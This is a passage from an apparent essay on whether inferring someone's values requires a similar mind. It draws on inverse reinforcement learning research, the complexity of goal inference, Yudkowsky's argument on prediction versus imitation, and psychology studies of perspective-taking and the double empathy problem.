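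If each question rules out half the remaining candidates, the longer list takes only 7 more questions than the shorter one, despite having 128 times as many candidates. Real questions seldom divide the candidates so evenly, and a longer list takes more computation to search. But a larger number of possible value systems doesn't by itself make the problem too hard for an observer with human-level ability.

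A short list of candidate value systems is dangerous when the true one isn't on it. Suppose the 8 systems come from three traits, which are whether someone puts family before money, company before quiet, and saving before spending. If the observer meets a visitor who cares only about how symmetrical things are, three answers will still leave exactly one candidate, and an observer that stops there will be confident and wrong. Further questions may produce answers that don't fit, but an observer that expects noisy choices can dismiss them as slips. It will never find the visitor's real values because they aren't on its list. The observer with 1,024 candidates is slower with Ruth but has a better chance with the visitor. The failure comes from the short list rather than the observer's architecture, since a human who knew about such visitors could add symmetry to the list.

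This counting assumes that the observer already knows the planner. If the list also contains each system with its signs reversed, paired with a planner that reverses them back, no question about Ruth's behaviour can distinguish the reversed version from the original.

### Learning the assumptions instead of sharing them

A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* accepted the theorem but doubted that understanding motives requires a special module. People learn what a doorknob is from a few clear examples, and the commenter thought an alien could learn what human motivation is in the same way. It would need about ten labelled examples, such as a person in a normal state of mind saying "I want to do X", and a lot of unlabelled information about humans. Its concept would then match ours except in odd cases. The alien would have to model the world in a way at least vaguely similar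 to ours, but it wouldn't need our drives or biases.

Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on agents. His reply defends the theorem, but it doesn't show that an observer needs the module. People used their own assumptions to write the labels, so an observer that learns from the labels picks up those assumptions indirectly. The observer may still make mistakes in unusual cases, but the commenter pointed out that in many of those, people themselves would ask what the question means.

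Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn a planner from data. They simulated agents moving around small grid worlds where some squares gave rewards and others penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or easily tempted by small rewards along the way, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network had to infer the rewards from the agents' movements. The researchers then planned using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum reward this collected.

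The theorem makes this impossible without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, the network first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. In another, the network had no reward data and began with a planner trained to imitate perfect agents, which was then adjusted to fit the observed behaviour. For comparison, they also trained networks with a fixed planner.

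| How the network got its planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that agents plan perfectly | 67% |
| Assumed noisy choices | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned it from scratch | 3% |

The networks that learned a planner with some help did best, even though the biases to look for weren't specified in advance. A wrong assumption about how the agent plans could lose most of the reward. When the agent was noisy but otherwise rational, the network that assumed perfect planning got only 8.5% of the reward, while the one that assumed noisy choices got about 91%.

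The network that learned from scratch illustrates the theorem unusually well. When the rewards stayed in place but the walls were moved, it correctly predicted a perfect agent's moves 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the network that had started from a perfect planner. Yet its estimate of the agent's goals was nearly worthless. The same was true for short-sighted and overconfident agents. An observer who judged the two networks by their predictions would have chosen the one that was worse at inferring goals.

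Shah and colleagues were cautious about their own method. When the agent was a perfect planner, they recovered 98% of the reward by replacing the neural network with an exact calculation, compared with 86% to 89% using the learning networks. The loss from approximate planning was therefore larger than the gain from flexibility. The networks date from 2019, and better ones might lose less. A more lasting limitation is that the agents were simulations with biases the researchers had programmed, and real people may plan differently from one kind of task to another.

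For the similarity claim, the experiment shows that an observer can acquire a usable planner without having a mind like the agent's. The network could account for an agent's temptation by small rewards without being tempted itself. But it had to start from either known rewards or the assumption that agents are nearly rational, and people supplied both.

### When the planner is slightly wrong

An observer that learns or copies a planner will never get it exactly right. As Skalse and Abate point out, a full account of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. The practical question is whether a small error in the observer's model of the planner causes only a small error in the inferred values.

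Their earlier analysis found that an observer who assumes people always choose perfectly has no guarantee of a correct inference if that assumption is false. If the observer only needs to know which actions are best, the noisy-choice formula works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But it fails if the observer is wrong about the agent's discount rate, which is how much less the agent cares about a reward it has to wait for.

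*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny error in the discount rate can make an observer's inference about values disastrously wrong. Suppose Ruth values a reward one step away at 0.91 of its full worth, but the observer thinks the figure is 0.90. Two reward functions could explain her trips to a café. They are identical, except that the second adds 900 points when she arrives and subtracts 1,000 when she leaves on the next step. At a rate of 0.90, the later loss counts as 900 and cancels the gain, so the observer expects the same behaviour from both functions and can't choose between them. At Ruth's real rate, the loss counts as 910, so the second function makes the trip 10 points worse, which could outweigh a real preference of 2 points for the café. Bigger numbers in the same ratio could make the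 error arbitrarily large.

Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can leave the observer with a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of small errors about how the environment responds to the agent's actions. These are worst cases, and few people have rewards as unusual as a 1,000-point penalty for leaving cafés. An observer could rule out such rewards in advance, but Skalse and Abate warn that this helps only if the true reward function is among those that remain, which was also the difficulty with the visitor who loved symmetry.

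Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found a worst case, in which an agent behaves almost exactly as the observer expects but the inferred reward is badly wrong. To construct it, they had to give the agent odd habits in just the actions the observer happened to see, which they thought unlikely in practice. They proved that under certain conditions the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the planner. The main condition is roughly that once an option becomes less attractive as the reward for something rises, further increases in that reward never make the option more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla.

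Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave open how often their main condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both points and give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, but Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank courses of action in opposite orders.

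Experiments by Hong and colleagues support their optimism in a limited setting. In grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the observer's model of planning led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for experts would misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and gradually mixed its behaviour into the observer's planning model. As the model became more like the players, the observer's estimate of the target steadily improved.

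Mistakes like these can even help an observer who knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, includes an example in which an agent stands near a dangerous hole with rewards on either side. A rational agent walks away whatever the rewards are, so an observer can't tell which it prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. To learn from this, the observer has to know that the person is overoptimistic. People who share this optimism may have an advantage if they recognise it in themselves, but a machine could use the same fact if someone told it.

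The results of Skalse and Abate and of Hong and colleagues are compatible because they assume very different amounts of prior knowledge. Skalse and Abate's theorems about the discount rate allow almost any reward function. In the landing game, the observer already knew that the players wanted to land on a pad and only had to infer a single number, the pad's location, so an imperfect model of human planning did little harm. Hong and colleagues also learned that model from recordings of the same players whose goal they were inferring. An observer meeting an unfamiliar kind of mind would have no such recordings and would not know that it was trying to land.

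## How much intelligence it takes to model a differently built mind

An observer needs starting assumptions to understand an unfamiliar kind of mind, and extra intelligence can't supply them. Even if the observer has these assumptions, or can learn them from someone who does, it might have to be extremely capable to work out the rest. The best argument for this comes from an essay about predicting text.

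### Why predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of every text on the internet. Developers train language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 on much the same task. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that comes next in the text. Yudkowsky argues that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it, so he disagrees with people who conclude that such a system can't become smarter than the people who wrote the text.

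Yudkowsky uses an imagined list to show that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts. Each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer might pick 101 and 103, multiply them, and write "10403, 101, 103". A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to work out 101 from 10403, which it can do by trying one prime after another. If the primes were 300 digits long, a computer could still write the line in an instant, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. He doesn't expect a GPT to find them either.

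The difficulty comes from the order of the numbers. If each line gave the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on the essay, points out that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. Inferring values poses the same problem, because an observer sees only Ruth's choices and must work back to the values that produced them.

Yudkowsky extends the point to people. Suppose someone asks you to make up random words, and your last one is "mongo". Saying it takes you no effort, but a mind that had read everything you ever posted online and then gave "mongo" a 20% chance of coming next would be doing something far harder. Similarly, predicting exactly which mistake another person will make is harder than making it, because the prediction takes detailed knowledge of that person and the mistake takes no skill.

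If this is right, modelling a mind may take much more intelligence than having one. This doesn't imply that being similar to a mind would make it easier to model. Yudkowsky compares predicting a person to predicting how a piece of flint will chip, which people do without behaving like flint. He would be surprised if GPTs ended up thinking as people do.

### How good the predictions have to be

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that GPTs should think very differently from humans and could in the limit become much smarter. But he doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction matters much for a system that is nowhere near perfect and can keep improving almost indefinitely. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which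 is in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians over 350 years. But a player who ignores the message and picks at random still wins a third of the time.

Christiano thought that matching GPT-4's actual accuracy was probably much easier than matching human performance at the tasks humans face. He also expected AI to transform the world well before its predictions were nearly perfect. The hardness claim therefore depends on how accurate the observer's predictions must be. An observer may need far less intelligence to predict Ruth about as well as her friends do, or as well as a stranger from another culture does, than to predict her every word.

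Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected to the examples about mistakes. He thought the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes, such as always underestimating how long a paper will take, is often to emulate the process that led to them. Other mistakes are random, and predicting them would be like predicting lottery numbers. He thought a mind that could foresee "mongo" would be far beyond superintelligence. If so, the task in that example isn't superintelligence-hard, because a superintelligence would fail at it too. His point about systematic mistakes does favour similar minds, since they already contain something close to the process they would need to emulate.

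A differently built observer may still be able to copy the other mind's reasoning. Christiano points out that a language model can predict directly how a news story will turn out, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. In the second case, it copies the person's steps, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do for people. Written reasoning can therefore give the observer some of what a shared architecture would, at least when the other mind writes its reasoning down.

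### Predicting a ranking instead of every word

Predicting how a mind would rank outcomes is different from predicting its words or actions. Suppose Ruth writes a 100-word email to the archive that wants her recipe cards. Even with only two equally likely choices for each word, she could write more than 10³⁰ different emails. She would refuse the archive's offer in nearly all of them, and an observer that knew this would understand what mattered to her even if it couldn't predict a single sentence.

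A complete ranking is also much smaller than a transcript. Ten possessions can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but 22 well-chosen pairwise comparisons are always enough to recover Ruth's order, provided she answers consistently.

Predicting what a mind will do is a different task from predicting how it ranks outcomes. A beginner at chess can't predict the next move of Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can predict with complete confidence that it will choose a winning position over a losing one. An observer could also predict everything a person does and still have that person's values backwards. So an argument that predicting actions takes enormous intelligence doesn't establish that predicting rankings does.

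Some rankings depend on a difficult prediction. Ruth might prefer whichever of two schools would make her daughter happier, and an observer given only the schools' names would have to work out what she believes about them. The task becomes easy if the observer only has to predict whether Ruth would rather her daughter be happy or unhappy. Much of the apparent difficulty of predicting values comes from incomplete descriptions of the outcomes.

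### An alien value that people understand

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is a story about a species whose greatest passion is sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The Pebblesorters have made heaps of 23 and 29 since their early days, and they find it absurd that a heap of 8 could be correct, but they can't explain what makes a heap correct. An ancient leader declared 91 correct, and it took centuries for educated Pebblesorters to become convinced that he was wrong. Two countries later fought a war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

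A reader who notices that all the correct heaps are prime can see why heaps of 91 and 1957 are incorrect, since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1957 is 19 × 103. She can also work out that a heap of 2,021, which the story never mentions, would be incorrect, because 2,021 is 43 × 47. She can judge this new case without caring about pebbles, and she may even understand the value better than the Pebblesorters do.

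She also has to separate their values from their mistakes. For a long time the Pebblesorters built heaps of 91. An observer that assumed they never made errors would conclude that they wanted such heaps and later changed their minds. Some of their own philosophers believe something like this, that opinions about heaps have drifted at random. The reader does better by assuming that the Pebblesorters care about primes and are bad at recognising large ones.

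The story contrasts with the list of prime products. Factoring a 600-digit product of two large primes is infeasible, but a computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, which is enough for an observer to know that a heap of that size would be incorrect. Even when a problem is too hard to work out in full, the part that matters for another mind's ranking may be easy.

Readers can work out what the Pebblesorters value partly because the rule is short and uses a concept they already have, prime numbers. Even so, one commenter on the story hadn't noticed the primes until someone else mentioned them. Another thought that human morality must be far more complicated than "prime numbers are good", and a third observed that readers would have missed a more complicated pattern. The example shows that a completely foreign value can be easy to grasp, but not whether this is still true when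 the value is also complex.

### How long a description of someone's values would be

One way to measure that complexity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest exact statement of a rule. A programmer could write the Pebblesorters' rule in a line or two. Human values would need a far longer description, because people care about many things and make many exceptions. But a brain is finite, so a complete statement of how it would rank outcomes must be finite too.

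Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing Ruth's values takes a million bits, and that 990,000 of them are the same for every human. An ideal yes/no answer supplies one bit, so an observer that already has the shared part needs at least 10,000 answers, and one that starts with nothing needs at least a million. If Ruth answers one question every ten seconds for eight hours a day, the first observer needs about three and a half days and the second needs about a year. The second observer can still learn Ruth's values, and it can then reuse the shared part, so learning her brother's values would take it only about another three and a half days.

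Real questions are much less informative than ideal ones, and nobody knows the true description length, but the calculation still shows that the data an observer needs can grow in proportion to that length. Computation is more worrying, because there are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit descriptions and no conceivable computer could check them one at a time. The observer needs a shortcut, and computer scientists have studied whether one exists for a closely related problem.

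### The complexity of inferring goals

The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people infer goals by running planning in reverse. Their model assumes that people tend to choose the actions that best achieve their goals, and then applies Bayes' rule:

Pr(goal | action, environment) ∝ Pr(action | goal, environment) × Pr(goal | environment)

A goal explains an action well if someone with that goal would probably act that way and the goal was fairly likely to begin with. To test the model, researchers showed people an agent moving through a maze with three possible destinations. In one example, people first guessed that it was heading for B, then switched to A as it kept moving, and the model's estimates changed in the same way.

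Blokpoel (2010) points out in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that these experiments were unusually simple. The agents had one main goal at a time, and their most probable goal was easy to compute. In everyday life, people often pursue several goals at once. Blokpoel describes a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. When the model has to infer any number of simultaneous goals, the problem becomes NP-hard.

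Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n². NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one might take very long. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in tractable time, though nobody has proved it. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate the difference between tractable and exponential growth:

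| Size of the problem (n) | Time if it grows as n² | Time if it grows as 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | about 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

Inferring someone's goals from their actions is difficult because goals can combine in so many ways. Suppose an observer knows that Ruth would take the coast road only if she wanted to see the sea, wanted to avoid the motorway, or didn't mind being late. When she takes it, the observer can rule out the one combination in which none of these is true. Each further action rules out other combinations, and the observer has to find one that fits all of her actions. Checking a single combination is easy, but 50 possible goals, each of which Ruth either has or lacks, make about a quadrillion combinations.

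Computer scientists call puzzles of this form 3SAT and have proved them NP-hard. In the proofs for a paper with the same title as the thesis, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues show how to turn any 3SAT puzzle into a case of goal inference. Each unknown becomes a goal, and each condition becomes an action. A fast method for inferring goals in every case would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

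Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, worked out which restrictions would make the problem tractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise the results:

| Restrictions | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Few observed actions, few actions to choose from, few goals at once | No |
| Few observed actions, few actions to choose from, few options for each goal | No |
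| Few goals at once, few options for each goal | Yes |
| One explanation is much more probable than the others, few options for each goal | Yes |

The options for a goal are the different things it could be. If the observer knows that Ruth wants something for dinner, for example, the options might be soup, curry or pasta. Every known way to make the problem tractable requires this list to be short. Limiting the number of actions isn't enough, and the earlier proofs show that more observations don't remove the worst cases either.

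Blokpoel argues that finding even an approximately best explanation is intractable in general. Reasoning about what people believe about one another's beliefs also seems to be hard. According to *Parameterized complexity of theory of mind reasoning in dynamic epistemic logic*, one formal version of this problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP, although the number of layers of belief isn't what makes it intractable.

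### Why these results apply to every observer

NP-hardness is a property of a problem, so it limits a human watching another human as much as it limits a machine or an alien doing the same. Zeppi and Blokpoel point out that even if all humans had the same possible intentions, the set could still be enormous, and an observer would still have to search it. Empathic inference doesn't remove this difficulty, because Ruth can use her own mind to check what someone with a given set of goals would do only after she has chosen which goals to imagine.

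Greater intelligence would help little in the worst cases. An observer that had to try every combination of yes-or-no goals would double its work with each additional goal, so a computer a billion times faster could handle only about 30 more goals in the same time. A superintelligence might discover better methods, but most computer scientists think no method is fast in every case. The proof therefore can't show that understanding values is superintelligence-hard, because if the worst cases were typical, a superintelligence would fail too.

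People infer one another's goals in moments, so everyday situations must have some structure that keeps the search for those goals short. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki attributes this structure to "mindshaping", in which imitation, teaching and social norms make people behave more predictably. Zeppi and Blokpoel think customs may limit how many goals people pursue at once, and teaching may make the link between goals and behaviour less ambiguous. But they found no known form of mindshaping that would keep the list of options for each goal short.

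Similar minds might have an advantage here, because the first goals Ruth thinks of may be a good shortlist of the ones Daniel is likely to have. We would need psychological evidence to know how good such shortlists are. But an alien might also be able to copy one or build its own from examples.

Researchers have already made progress in automating the search. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that infers an agent's goals while the agent is still acting, even when its actions don't succeed. The system assumes that the agent plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes inference over a fixed set of goals as tractable with recent methods, and focuses on the harder case where the set is very large or infinite. An observer trying to understand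 an alien would face this harder case, at least at first.

### Would it take "scientific lifetimes"?

Yudkowsky earlier estimated that a complex, unfamiliar mind would take "scientific lifetimes" to unravel. This is most plausible for an observer who works alone, watches in silence, and has to think of every hypothesis herself. Human scientists would usually face fewer constraints.

If the other mind can talk, it can suggest hypotheses about itself. If the visitor who cared only about symmetry could say so, the observer could add that missing possibility to the list and test it by offering the visitor choices.

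Language doesn't remove all the difficulty of understanding another mind's values. The Pebblesorters could answer questions about particular heaps but couldn't state their rule, and people often can't state the rules behind their own values either. A mind might also lie, or use words for concepts that the observer lacks. In *Intentional communication*, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues extended the model of goal inference to people who act to communicate, and found that interpreting them is also intractable without suitable restrictions.

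Still, a cooperative speaker can make the task easier for a listener. In van Rooij and colleagues' model, the speaker predicts how the listener will interpret each possible action and chooses one that will convey the intended meaning. A speaker who wants to be understood has reason to avoid ambiguous actions, whereas someone going about her own business doesn't. Listeners can also ask for clarification, which researchers on conversation call repair. *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations and complexity analysis to support the idea that a simple form of repair reduces the computation needed to work out what someone means.

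A large archive of diaries, arguments, court judgments and advice also helps in modelling a differently built mind, because it contains millions of cases in which members of a species explain their preferences to each other. Recordings of an unfamiliar species' behaviour, with no explanations, would be much less useful. A program can fit a model to such an archive, as happens when developers train language models on human writing. But the writers usually had readers like themselves in mind, so they may have left out whatever every reader already knew.

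Many observers can also share the work. If a problem would take a hundred scientific lifetimes of 40 years each, a team of 500 could in principle finish it in eight years. That assumes the work divides perfectly, but some discoveries have to wait for others. Extra observers help much less when the search grows exponentially. If each added yes-or-no goal doubles the search, a thousand observers could cover only about ten more goals than one could. The team would do best if its members could study different parts of the alien's values and combine their findings, as economists and doctors can each understand something about Ruth without understanding all of her.

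"Scientific lifetimes" seems too long an estimate for reaching a modest standard if the alien is talkative and a large team has an extensive library to work with, though this is untested. It might be too short if the alien is silent and left no records. Both aliens could have the same architecture, so the estimate depends at least as much on the available evidence as on how differently the alien thinks.

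### When the hardness claim would be true

The hardness claim holds only if the other mind's values are too complex for a short description to predict most of its rankings. If a short description were enough, a human-level observer could learn it and reach the pass mark without knowing the exceptions. The mind would also have to be unable or unwilling to explain itself in terms the observer could learn. Otherwise, the observer could get many hypotheses about its values by asking.

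The observer would also have to remain stuck even with more time, data, computers and co-workers. This could happen if the right model were too large for anyone to hold in mind, couldn't be split into parts that different people could understand, and couldn't be found by any search program people could write. A much more capable mind would then have to succeed where people failed. This requirement excludes cases where the evidence fits opposite values equally well or where the search would fail at any realistic speed.

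These conditions are easiest to meet when the mind being observed is far more capable than a human. Suppose a superintelligence preferred elegant proofs to clumsy ones, and its proofs were a billion pages long. People could know that it valued elegance, because it told them so, and still be unable to say which of two proofs it would prefer. A program that could predict this might need to be about as capable as the superintelligence.

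Ruth's brain produces her rankings with a human amount of computation. An observer of roughly equal ability with the right model of her shouldn't need vastly more, apart from some loss of speed if it runs the model on very different machinery. For minds like hers, the hardness claim would therefore have to rest almost entirely on the difficulty of finding the model.

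## Evidence from people who are alike and people who differ

If the hard part of understanding a human mind is finding the right model of it, other people should have an advantage because their own minds are similar. People who lack some part of typical human cognition should struggle wherever that part matters. Psychologists have tested versions of both predictions, although many of their experiments measured something other than values.

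### Imagining another person's view and asking for it

Most people think they would understand someone better by putting themselves in that person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people whether this would improve performance on one of eight tests of understanding others. About 68% said it would, and the rest split evenly between expecting no difference and expecting a worse result.

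The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, volunteers judged strangers from pictures or short videos. They named the emotion in a face or posture, guessed a mental state from a photograph of someone's eyes, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or tried to spot lies. The researchers told some volunteers to imagine being the person they saw and gave a control group no special instructions. The volunteers told to imagine took longer and found the task harder, but were slightly less accurate on average (d = −0.26). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

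The loss wasn't consistent. In one experiment with fake smiles, imagining made people significantly less accurate, and in a repeat it made them significantly more accurate. Some experiments also tried other strategies, such as copying the other person's expression or thinking especially hard. None significantly improved accuracy, and two significantly reduced it, following one's intuition and consulting one's own feelings. The second is close to what Yudkowsky calls empathic inference, but only one experiment tested it.

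Imagining another person's perspective did change people's answers. In one puzzle, a girl puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister moves it to a red one. Volunteers who tried to take the girl's perspective thought she was less likely to look first in the red container, so they were relying less on their own knowledge. But Eyal and colleagues warn that relying less on oneself doesn't necessarily make someone more accurate about another person. If Ruth and her brother both treasure the recipe cards, he may guess worse after setting his own attachment aside. They cite a 1987 experiment by Hoch in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their spouse agreed with them about everything.

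The next nine experiments tested predictions about something closer to values. In most of them, volunteers predicted how a romantic partner or a stranger they had just met would rate films, jokes, works of art, statements of opinion, or activities such as bowling. Imagining the other person's position again did not help, as it slightly increased the average error (d = 0.16) and made no difference to the number of exactly correct predictions.

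One of these experiments shows that people can become less self-centred without becoming more accurate. When people imagined being their partner, the correlation between their predictions and their own opinions fell from 0.57 to 0.37 (a correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated). The correlation with their partner's real opinions barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. They did get more answers exactly right (6.0 out of 21 instead of 4.9), but imagining had no such benefit in the next experiment, which used the same statements.

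The next experiment also compared partners with strangers. Without special instructions, people's predictions of a partner's opinions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the partner's actual opinions. For a stranger, after a short introductory conversation, the correlation was only 0.07, so sharing a human cognitive architecture did little by itself to make predictions accurate. The higher accuracy for partners came from what people knew about them or from couples agreeing with each other to begin with.

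But these were questions on which people differ, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. The experiment didn't test preferences that people share, such as eating dinner over being burned. Humans have a huge number of these shared preferences, and a shared architecture should help most in predicting them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much a human observer already knows about a stranger that an alien would have to learn.

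In the final experiment, the researchers compared imagining a partner's opinions with asking about them. They recruited 104 couples, and one member of each couple predicted the other's ratings of 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale.

| What the predictor did first | Average error, in points | Correlation with the partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 0.50 | 4.9 |
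| Wrote about a day in the partner's life as if living it | 1.71 | 0.39 | 4.0 |
| Asked the partner about half the statements | 1.15 to 1.21 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 6.4 to 7.4 |
| Asked the partner about all the statements | 0.88 | 0.81 | 8.6 |

Random guessing would get about three exactly right. Five minutes of asking questions improved the predictions a great deal, while five minutes of imagining made the average error significantly larger. Even the people who asked questions were often off by a point, because they heard their partner's opinions in words and had to turn them into numbers.

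People who asked about half the statements improved on that half but did no better than the control group on the rest. This is partly because the questionnaire's statements were deliberately unrelated, so a partner's view of one revealed little about the others. Still, the people who asked were mostly repeating answers they had just heard, so their success is weak evidence of how they would judge new cases. A better test would let people ask about some choices and then score them on related ones.

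The predictors also overestimated their accuracy, believing on average that they had got 13.7 answers exactly right when they had got 6.2. Their confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy.

Every observer in these experiments was human, so the experiments compared instructions, not degrees of similarity. People in the control groups may have been simulating the other person without being told to, so the results suggest only that deliberately doing more empathic inference doesn't reliably help, not that empathic inference is useless. The results also suggest that new information helps. Observers with quite different architectures could get the same information if they could ask the questions and understand the replies.

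### Using someone else's reaction

People can also use another person's reaction to predict their own, without having to imagine the experience. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, studied how well undergraduates predicted their own enjoyment. One experiment, with 25 participants, used five-minute speed dates. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, some women based their prediction on the man's profile and photograph. Others saw only a report of how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted their enjoyment more accurately. Another experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers, had a similar result.

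The participants didn't expect this. Discover's *In terms of enjoyment other people know you better than you do* reports that 84% of the women thought the kind of information in the profile would be more useful for a future date with a different man.

Gilbert's advice, as National Geographic describes it, is to use other people as "living simulators". The other woman had been on the date, so she didn't have to imagine the man's manner or the awkward silences. Her reaction was useful because the two women reacted in similar ways. This supports one part of the similarity claim, that similar minds make good models of each other.

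The resemblance that matters here, though, is between the two women. A clerk or a computer with no taste in men could carry the report from one to the other. By the same reasoning, an observer that is nothing like Ruth can still use her resemblance to other people, as long as it has their reports and knows whose reactions tend to match hers.

These experiments measured how well people predicted their own feelings about a brief event. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) applies the finding to an eight-day cruise and advises readers to ask any passenger who has just got off the boat, but that passenger might be forty years older and have different tastes. The method also gives no guidance about outcomes nobody has experienced, and a person's values cover many of those.

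### The double empathy problem

Comparisons between autistic and non-autistic people come closer to varying how alike two minds are. Psychologists long explained the social difficulties of autistic people as an impaired ability to read other minds. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they experience the world very differently. He called this the double empathy problem. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do you feel me?* that he based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a limited amount of interview-style research, so the experiments came later.

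If autistic people simply have a mindreading deficit, they should be worse than non-autistic people at reading everyone. If similarity matters instead, each group should read its own members better. A fair test therefore needs both autistic and non-autistic people as observers and as the people observed.

Catherine Crompton and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2020, using a task similar to the game of telephone. Seventy-two adults formed nine chains of eight. The first person in each chain heard a story and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. Three chains were entirely autistic, three entirely non-autistic, and three mixed. The mixed chains lost more of the story's details, while the autistic chains kept about as many as the non-autistic ones. People in the mixed chains also reported less rapport, the sense of getting along with the other person.

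Crompton and colleagues published a larger test in 2025, with 311 participants, and did not find the main result again. Mixed chains passed on information as well as matched chains did, though people still tended to prefer exchanges with members of their own group. The larger study deserves more weight, partly because the earlier one had only three chains of each kind. If the second person in a chain forgets half the story, the six people after her can't recover it, so one forgetful person could noticeably lower the score for a whole condition.

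Neither study measured how well people understood one another's values. Retelling a story takes attention, memory and clear speech, but it doesn't require predicting what the storyteller wants. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson also note in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (2023) that the 2020 experiment did not directly measure mindreading.

Cheang and colleagues measured something closer, called empathic accuracy. They filmed two autistic and two non-autistic people describing events that had made them happy, sad, angry or afraid, along with a neutral event. The analysis included 81 viewers from the general population, who watched ten clips and continuously rated how strongly the narrator was feeling the emotion. Each viewer's score was the correlation between these ratings and the narrator's own.

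| Narrator's emotion | Accuracy with non-autistic narrators | Accuracy with autistic narrators |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 0.78 |

In this sample, viewers were significantly less accurate with the autistic narrators for these two emotions, but not for anger, fear or the neutral event. They named the emotion equally well for both groups. Even with the less familiar kind of narrator, they followed how the narrators' feelings rose and fell very well.

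With two narrators in each group, the difference might also come from those particular people. One autistic narrator with an unusually still face could lower the average. The researchers had predicted that viewers with more autistic traits would do relatively better with the autistic narrators, but they did not. This was a weak test, because even the viewers with the highest scores averaged 28.9 on a questionnaire where autistic people average 35.2, and the researchers did not ask them whether they had a diagnosis. The study also tested only one direction of Milton's hypothesis.

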